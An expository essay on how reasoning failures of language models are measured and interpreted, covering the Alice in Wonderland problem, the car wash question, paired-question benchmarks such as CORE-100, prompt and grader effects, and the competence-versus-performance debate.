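With only 100 original problems, a loss of two or three points can easily go undetected, so a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that there was no drop. Stronger models can also lose accuracy on rewritten problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) measured drops for Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and three Llama models, but the size depended heavily on how strictly the researchers filtered the new questions. Grok 3's drop was a statistically insignificant 1.1% with no filter and 14.0% with the strictest one.

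A smaller experiment avoids most of these objections. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

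No number in the problem is above seven, and the researchers asked each version at least 30 times. The swings were far too large for chance. When Alice had four brothers and one sister, a 2023 version of GPT-4 was nearly always right. When she had four sisters and one brother, it was nearly always wrong. Averaged over four versions, GPT-4o scored 58.9% and Claude 3 Opus 50.7%, while most other models stayed below 40%. (The versions also differ in whether they mention the brothers or the sisters first, so the numbers may not be the only influence.)

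Control questions narrowed down the cause. One kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which also requires adding Alice to her sisters. Models that had failed the original problem did well on this one, and most of the swings in accuracy disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and add one. They had difficulty recognising that the question about her brother required the same step.

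Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for signs that models had been trained on the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a month after the problem became public in 2024, did almost perfectly on it but poorly on an unpublished variant in which Alice and Bob are brother and sister. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on the original problem showed the same pattern. Training on the problem could therefore plausibly explain Claude's result, although a month left little time for it.

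Reasoning models did better, but not reliably. In another variant, everyone in a group is friends with everyone else, and the question is how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on a benchmark of advanced school mathematics and 0.3% on the friends problem. By contrast, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged over 70% on this and two harder variants, and their scores varied little between versions. The researchers could not rule out that those two models had been trained on similar questions.

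These results are strong evidence that a model can have a skill but apply it unreliably. They are narrower than the paper's title suggests because they come from a few closely related problems, which Nezhurina and colleagues name as a key limitation. The paper came out in January 2026, but its main models date from 2023 to early 2025.

### Details that may or may not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested problems with an extra statement that seems relevant but should not affect the answer, such as the one about the smaller jars on the shelf. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models worked examples with similar irrelevant statements did not fix this. The researchers saw it as a serious flaw in the models' ability to tell which information matters.

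People who write arithmetic problems seldom mention a number for no reason. If a problem about adding up fruit mentions that some of it is unusually small, a solver may suspect that the writer wants the small fruit left out. A model that leaves it out for this reason has misinterpreted what the writer meant, but its reasoning from that interpretation may be sound.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this explanation. The original questions with added statements were not publicly available, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. For example, it accepted a statement about a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well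 change the total.

On all 945 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 that passed, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. Improvements in newer models cannot explain why GPT-4o's drop disappeared, because it was one of the models in the 2024 experiment.

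Using one language model to choose questions for others could skew the results. The statements that GPT-5.5 recognises as irrelevant may be the ones other models also find easy to ignore, so the filter could have removed good trick questions along with ambiguous ones. Claude Opus also judged the statements and accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed. The models' drops were indistinguishable from zero under either judge, but both judges were language models. The experiment used new statements, so it also can't establish how many of the original ones were ambiguous.

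Malek and colleagues tried irrelevant sentences that are harder to mistake for part of the calculation, such as a remark that someone is generous and enjoys sharing food. They added 60 of them to word problems that already mentioned some people irrelevant to the answer. Averaged over four versions of the task, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 68% to 39% and o1's from 45% to 36%. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain these drops, but 60 extra sentences also make a problem much longer, and models may overlook an essential fact in a long text even when they can distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

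An irrelevant detail can mislead a model in at least three ways. The model may misjudge what matters. It may interpret an unclear question differently from the person who wrote it, which a tester can check for by asking several people whether they would use the detail. It may also lose track of a fact among many others, which a tester can check for by adding the same amount of text about something plainly unrelated.

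### Why one total score is hard to interpret

Many benchmarks report a single average for all their questions. That average is a valid measure of reasoning only if differences between scores mainly reflect differences in reasoning. A test that combines letter counting, altered puzzles and irrelevant details does not meet this condition, because a model can lose points through its tokenizer, its memory of old puzzles or its interpretation of an unclear sentence. Questions with hidden constraints or false premises would add other causes.

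Two reasoning models that came out about five weeks apart, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, show how much the mixture matters. In the experiments by Malek and colleagues, both solved 59.8% of the 97 puzzles with easy answers. But o1 succeeded in all of the letter-counting tasks on shorter paragraphs, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 5%. On word problems with irrelevant people but no extra sentences, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by 68% to 45%. Combining the last two results in different proportions gives these imaginary benchmarks:

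| Mixture of questions | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half letter counting, half irrelevant people | about 73% | about 36% |
| One-tenth letter counting, nine-tenths irrelevant people | about 51% | about 61% |

Which model scores higher depends on how many questions of each kind the test-maker happened to include. The mix of questions also affects comparisons over time. If a developer taught DeepSeek-R1 to spell words out before counting, its score on the first benchmark could rise by nearly 50 points, and someone who saw only the total might mistake this for a breakthrough in reasoning.

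The experiments that revealed most about the causes of wrong answers compared matched questions. The question about football fans distinguished errors caused by remembering a puzzle from errors caused by being unable to solve it, and the question about the number of girls distinguished errors in arithmetic from errors in understanding family relations. A benchmark can preserve this information by reporting separate scores for each kind of question and its control questions.

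A combined score would be easier to defend if models that did well on one kind of trick question generally did well on the others too. Evidence for this would have to come from models of similar age and size. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so even scores on unrelated skills will rise together across generations.

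## The car wash question examined in detail

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the car wash question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The poster had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four said to walk. Those answers show only that each assistant failed once. Other testers have since asked the question hundreds of times, varying the instructions, the distance and the facts, and their results help show how far a stronger conclusion is justified.

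### Repeating the question

Opper, which gives software developers access to many models through one service, published a larger test four days after the post. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 models said to walk and 11 said to drive. Opper then asked every model the question ten more times.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
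| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time, then wrong ten times in a row. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first, then right six times out of ten. A tester who stopped after one answer would have misjudged both.

Even ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly each time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result cannot exclude at the 95% level:

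(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that scored 0 out of 10 might therefore be right as often as 26% of the time. Wunderlich concludes that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero, but ten attempts can't establish that for any one of them. A model that is right one time in ten would still score zero in about 35% of such tests. It takes 59 wrong answers in a row to bring the upper limit on a model's success rate below 5%.

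Only about one in twenty models with a success rate near 26% would score zero, so it is very unlikely that all 33 models had rates near that level. Most must have been right rarely or never under Opper's conditions.

By the same calculation, a model that was right ten times out of ten could have a true success rate as low as 74%. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 35 models answered once each, and Grok 4 said to walk. The poll let models answer in their own words, which may have affected the answer. Chance could also explain it, since a model with a 90% success rate would get ten right answers in a row about 35% of the time and still fail about a tenth of later attempts.

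### Settings and stated reasons

Opper's main test used no system prompt, so the models received no instructions before the question. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with all other settings at the provider's defaults. For some models, those defaults determine whether they write out intermediate steps. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off.

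Opper's results partly support him. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. In the later poll, the reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.20 answered "drive" and their non-reasoning versions answered "walk". But neither reasoning nor size fully explains which models passed. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was right only twice in ten tries, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

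The scores are also hard to interpret because a right answer does not always show that a model noticed the hidden constraint. Sonar correctly said to drive once, but it argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that a 50-metre walk therefore pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument about food but concluded that the user should walk.

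Sonar Pro, a related model, gave the correct reason in the later poll, but it also identified the question as the "car wash test" and cited web pages about it. A model that has just read the solution may give a correct answer without being able to solve a similar question that nobody has written about.

Some of the wrong answers were less absurd than they looked. Opper published the reasons behind each choice, and five of Claude Opus 4.1's ten answers treated the walk as a preliminary trip to look around, prepare or pay. Three of those five chose "walk" while stating plainly that the user would still need to drive the car there to have it washed.

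The model may have interpreted the question as being about how to make a first visit, an odd reading but one that would make walking sensible. Or it may have chosen walking because the distance was short, then made up the first visit to justify it. We can't tell which happened from the written reasons, because a model's explanation need not describe what led to its answer. The model also had to choose between two words, so it couldn't give a reply that would have settled the matter, such as "walk over to check the queue, then fetch the car".

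### Changing the instructions

Jo took up the question because InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, had once answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk". Jo wanted to know which part of the program's instructions was responsible. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions.

| Instructions before the question | Share of right answers |
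|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and the STAR method | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

One of the facts about the user was that her car was parked in her driveway. STAR stands for Situation, Task, Action and Result, a formula that job candidates use to structure their interview answers. Here it required the model to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action. The STAR instruction helped much more than the facts about the user, even though it didn't mention where the car was.

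Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written a sentence about moving the car, "drive" becomes a more likely continuation.

The difference between 30% and 85% is too large to attribute to chance. Jo also credits the last two additions with gains of 10 and 5 percentage points, but with 20 attempts these gains amount to two more correct answers and one more, so the experiment can't show that either addition helped.

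After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. Given no other instructions, Claude corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this question gives a strong hint, so it is a poor test of whether a model can find its own mistake. The result does suggest that Claude could use the missing fact once something drew attention to it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) also found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models could often supply such facts outside the original task.

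Two weeks later Jo published a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). InterviewMate was now answering "walk", although its instructions still included STAR. The instructions had grown to more than 60 lines, with rules about style, length and the exact use of numbers. Jo tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the short STAR prompt and with the full InterviewMate prompt.

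With the short prompt, Claude answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and in all 100 attempts of a second test. With the same instruction inside the long InterviewMate prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Someone who tested only one of the prompts would have concluded either that the problem was solved or that the model was incapable of solving it.

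Jo thinks the long prompt did harm by making Claude state its conclusion before reasoning. One of the prompt's rules was to "lead with specifics". In a separate trial, Claude began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

That trial illustrates the explanation well, but most of the failures weren't like it. If Claude had usually reasoned correctly after committing to the wrong answer, its responses would have mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile none of the 20 did, and with the second only seven did. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which left little room for reasoning. Jo didn't vary these instructions one at a time, so any of them could have caused the drop.

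The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score with the short prompt could partly reflect a better model. Both studies used one question and models from one company.

### Changing the distance

Repeated answers reveal how often a model says "walk", but not what the choice depends on. Li and colleagues investigated this with seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. With such a model, researchers can read the probability of each possible next word directly instead of collecting many answers. They calculated a score for each version of the question:

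s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, a positive score favours walking, and a negative score favours driving. The logarithms are natural, so each 2.3 points corresponds to a factor of ten.

Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of a question about a car wash 100 metres away. Across this question and similar ones about a petrol station and a tyre shop, those six models favoured the right answer in only 9 of 108 cases. The seventh, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in 16 of its 18 cases.

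The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. The distance to the car wash shouldn't matter, because the car has to get there in any case. A model that based its answer on this hidden constraint would favour driving at every distance.

None of the models behaved this way. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to the coffee shop. The constraint lowered the whole curve, on average by between 2.0 and 10.1 points depending on the model. If d is the distance and δ is the size of this shift, which is negative, the pattern is approximately:

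s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

The table gives the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Drives to coffee shop from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
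| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the shift. At 10 metres, it was about 4,400 times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive" for the coffee shop, but only about 130 times as likely for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made a large difference, but the preference for walking short distances was so strong that "walk" was still by far the more likely answer.

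GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking anywhere. For a coffee shop, it chose driving at 500 metres and only slightly favoured walking at 10 metres, so a small shift towards driving was enough to make it choose driving to the car wash at every distance. Its choice depended on distance just as the other models' did, although on the original question it looks like the only one that understood the problem.

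Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but for some models it varied more than that suggests. The shift for Qwen3-8B was 8.8 points at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. There is stronger evidence that the curves have a similar shape, with correlations of at least 0.80 for every model and all three errands. The researchers read the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so the scores measure its first inclination.

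That may be why GPT-OSS-120B did so much worse in Opper's test, where it was right once in ten attempts. Opper's requirement that the model give a reason, along with its other settings, may have changed the result. The 50-metre distance in Opper's question can't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues found that the model favoured driving at every distance. The same model therefore passes or fails this question depending on how the tester obtains the answer.

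### Changing one fact

GPT-OSS-120B's success shows why testers need paired questions for hidden constraints too. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that took the constraint into account will switch to "walk", but one that habitually answers "drive" will not.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of this kind. In one pair, the researchers changed only one word, from "couch" to "lamp". A person can carry a lamp a short distance on foot, but a couch is too heavy to carry even if the distance is short. Two people compared the versions in each pair side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed, and the versions differed in length by an average of a quarter of a word.

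For every pair there is a constrained answer, which is the right one when the constraint applies. Let p_A be how often a model chooses it when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it chooses it when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always responds correctly to the change has a selectivity of 1. One that ignores the change has a selectivity of 0, whichever answer it favours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares of right answers, p_A and 1 − p_R, and follows directly from selectivity:

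balanced accuracy = ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = (1 + S)/2

Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026. The table shows the score calculations for two of them, for the people who had judged the questions, and for a hypothetical model that always chooses the constrained answer, such as "drive".

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
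| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Always the constrained answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

On a conventional test, which asks only the questions with a constraint, the imaginary model would score 100%, tying with Claude Opus 4.6 for first place and beating the human raters. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

All ten real models made more mistakes by applying a constraint that was absent than by missing one that was present. They chose the constrained answer unnecessarily in 12% to 39% of cases, so each model's conventional score was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than its balanced accuracy. Right answers to trick questions can therefore mislead as much as wrong ones. A model that answers "drive" may be right only because it tends to choose the constrained answer, a tendency that would make it wrong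 about the gift card.

Scoring the pairs also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from fifth to second. The differences near the top are small for a test with 100 pairs. The leader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a selectivity of 0.876 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92), and its interval overlaps those of the next four models. GPT-5.4's lower position is much more certain.

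Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, but the comparison is biased in the raters' favor. Li and colleagues calculated the human score from the same ratings they had used to discard disputed scenarios, so a new group of people would probably score lower.

Selectivity also weights both kinds of mistake equally, though they often aren't equally serious. Someone who drives a short distance to collect a lamp has wasted a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to the car wash has to go home and start again. A cautious assistant might reasonably accept more of the first mistake to avoid the second. Its selectivity would then be a poor measure of how useful its advice is, even though it would still correctly measure how closely its answers follow the constraint.

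The wording may also have affected the answers. Raters found the versions without a constraint less natural, scoring them about 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with about 4 for the originals. A model might take an odd question as a sign of a hidden catch and choose the cautious answer for that reason. Claude drafted the scenarios, all of them are in English, and the forced choice again excluded advice with more caveats.

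### Objects that have to be there

The car wash question is an unusually hard example of its kind. Before building CORE-100, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), a broader set of 500 prompts. Its prompts involve obstacles such as places that don't offer the service, tools that can't do the job and shops that are closed. When a hidden constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average.

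The models' accuracy was 61.5% on questions where an object had to be at the destination, compared with between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four types. For 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, which fits the results of varying the distance.

CORE-100 shows the same weakness. Across the ten models combined, 73% of answers were constrained when an object had to be present, compared with at least 92% for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

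| Model | Right answers when an object had to be present |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models have not solved the car wash problem is true of several models, but two of the ten made no such mistakes here. On HOB, where models answered in their own words, those two, Claude and Gemini, correctly answered 80.6% and 91.1% of the questions about objects that had to be present. The weakness therefore varies widely between models of roughly the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit shared by all language models. The detailed figures from CORE-100 are also tentative, since only 16 of its pairs were about objects that had to be present and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

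Training on the famous question could account for some of the recent successes. It probably does not explain the success of Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of five models to answer correctly ten times out of ten in the test Opper published four days after the Mastodon post. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, told IBM Think that the question no longer worked as a challenge because models had learned it. But 22 models still said to walk in Opper's later poll, including Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6.

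### Testing remedies and graders

Jo found that the right instruction could raise a model's score from 0% to 85%, but tested only a question whose right answer was "drive". An instruction that made the model say "drive" more often in general would have produced the same improvement. To find out whether a remedy makes a model more selective, a tester also has to try it on the version of the question without the constraint.

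Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100 with four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions needed for the goal, and to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement. Breaking the goal into steps and resources raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, although it was already one of the most selective models. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

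A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1's score on questions with a constraint hardly changed, so a conventional test would not have shown any harm. But the model now applied constraints to many questions that had none, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

GPT-5.4's results are harder to reconcile with Jo's. Nearly all the constraints it missed involved objects that had to be present, as in the car wash question, so it had plenty of room to improve. Yet each of the three instructions raised its score on questions with a constraint by only 0.4 percentage points. But on HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of constraint questions it answered correctly in all ten tries from 71.8% to 82.4%.

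CORE-100 required the chosen letter on the first line of the response, while HOB had no such rule. Under that rule, any reasoning in a model's visible answer comes too late to affect its choice. Jo suspected the same problem in InterviewMate's long prompt. Li and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and scoring, so the format may explain only part of the disagreement. Their results do show that these instructions failed under these conditions, though each instruction had only one wording.

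Models that had been missing the constraint did better when the question stated it. For example, adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry should help more than adding that it had a light grey cover. Across the benchmark, a clause stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause of similar length. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not missed any constraints, did not improve.

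Scoring can also introduce errors. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and classified any response that contained both as ambiguous. Since most good explanations mention both options, every set of instructions scored 0%. Jo then rewrote the program to look for phrases that made a recommendation.

Li and colleagues found a less obvious fault when they used a language model as the grader, as many researchers do. They gave 480 responses to GPT-5.4 to mark, along with a description of the constraint that each pair was about. It correctly marked all 360 responses to questions with a constraint. But when the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of the 96 right answers as wrong, apparently because the description led it to apply the constraint anyway. When the researchers gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it marked all 480 correctly.

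## Does a wrong answer show that the ability is missing?

In Jo's experiments, one instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. Someone who had seen only the failures could easily have concluded that the model was unable to answer the question. It is just as easy to credit a model with an ability it lacks, because after any failure someone can claim that a better prompt would have worked.

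### Ability and performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows, and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

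Babies apparently know more about gravity than their everyday behaviour shows. They drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore used puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because Nim failed even though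 he didn't have to speak.

Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, finds that some wrong answers show a missing ability and others do not. Some programs label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance. Another experiment trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. Their accuracy stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether shapes touched. Firestone could find no comparable reason to discount this failure.

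"What a system knows" is an awkward phrase for a language model, since people disagree about whether it knows anything. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, avoid it with a conditional definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, for a model M and a task φ that testers measure in a particular way:

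A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

The background conditions include the prompt and the way the software picks each next piece of text. "Directed at φ" stands in for trying, and Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for it that doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. The output should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question also gets this sum right, but its answer won't change with the numbers.

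By this standard, Claude's 85% does not yet establish an ability, because Jo never tried a version of the question in which "walk" was the right answer.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more than one wrong answer. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions and discards outputs that were not attempts at the task. The tester may conclude that the ability is missing only if the model doesn't succeed reliably under any of those conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about finding weaknesses that further training could fix, calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The cause could be random variation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that extracts the answer.

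### Obstacles that can hide an ability

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability, but they seldom ask what else could have gone wrong when a model does badly. Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect of other causes of failure "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds of obstacle that researchers overlook.

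A model can fail a test because of a demand that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in long, nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

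A model may also answer wrongly because it has done too little computation. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it writes anything. In one of its test questions, which closely resembles a Winograd schema, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With the same question and the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

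The third is interference from another process inside the model. Researchers studying small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic found that a network could contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still disrupted its results. The errors on the altered chameleon puzzle may have a similar cause, though that experiment covered only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

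It is often unclear whether something a test demands is separate from the ability it is meant to measure. Language models do well at completing patterns of letters such as ABC → ABE, MNO → ?, but do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they run a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Both sides accept that the scores drop, but they disagree about whether someone who is good at analogies should also be able to count along an unfamiliar alphabet, which is a question about what "analogy" should mean.

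Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands matter. They tested each of 13 models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, in a more demanding and a less demanding way. The models had learned only to predict text, with no further training to answer questions.

| Skill | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Significantly smaller gap in larger models? |
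|---|---|---|---|
| Completing digit patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes |
| Resisting a tempting answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of two answers | No |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the word's probability directly | Yes |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes |

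The less demanding tests generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be widest for the smallest models. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. On the two skills they tried, the model showed its ability earlier in training when the test was less demanding.

The trick questions are the exception in the table. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Larger models gave the tempting answers a much higher probability than the right ones. Small models gave the right answers a slightly higher probability than the tempting ones, but gave other, stranger answers a much higher probability than either. A test that compares only $1.50 with $3 therefore credits these small models with solving a problem they could not solve. Making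 a test less demanding can remove the need for part of the ability being tested, as well as the obstacle.

### The dispute over GPT-3

People argued about this question at length after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, without the later training that steers today's assistants towards useful answers. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) found that it handled ordinary factual questions well, so he tried questions that nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that a foot has two, and that you "sporgle a morgle" by using a sporgle. Lacker concluded that it wasn't quite able to say that a question was nonsense or that it didn't know the answer.

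Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published more examples that August. In the best known, a thirsty person with a bad cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that GPT-3 did not understand how the world works. But a passage about someone who can't smell a suspicious drink also reads like the start of a poisoning scene. GPT-3's continuation is wrong as a prediction about juice but reasonable as fiction, and the prompt didn't make clear which one Marcus and Davis wanted.

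Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3, answered such criticism by arguing that sampling a model's answers can show that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. A wrong answer might result from the prompt, the settings or chance.

The first half of this rule is too generous to models. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every piece of text at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, yet it has almost no real abilities. Lucky successes are not rare on questions with two possible answers. The second half is true if "show" means "prove", but failures can still be good evidence that an ability is missing, as they were with Nim Chimpsky.

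Repeating a question sometimes shows that neither side has described the model well. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that GPT-3, when asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, gave four confident answers that contradicted one another. In one, it said this was safe because spiral stairs curve outwards. The contradictions suggest that GPT-3 had no settled answer, though someone who saw only that reply might think it had a false belief about stairs.

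Nonsense questions allowed a direct test of Branwen's point. Lacker's prompt listed questions with straightforward answers, so the most likely continuation was another straightforward answer. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* started from his examples and tested whether a different prompt would help. In one set of trials, the model could reply "yo be real" to a question that made no sense. It did so for five of six questions that applied a property to the wrong kind of thing, such as how many kidneys a pencil has or how much red weighs. It answered the sixth, about the volume of a square, with a formula. It also handled all five sensible rewrites correctly, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

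The argument resumed in 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender published new examples in *The Economist*. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter thought this showed that GPT-3 had no idea how little it understood. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, by rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, responded with another "yo be real" prompt. With this prompt, GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense.

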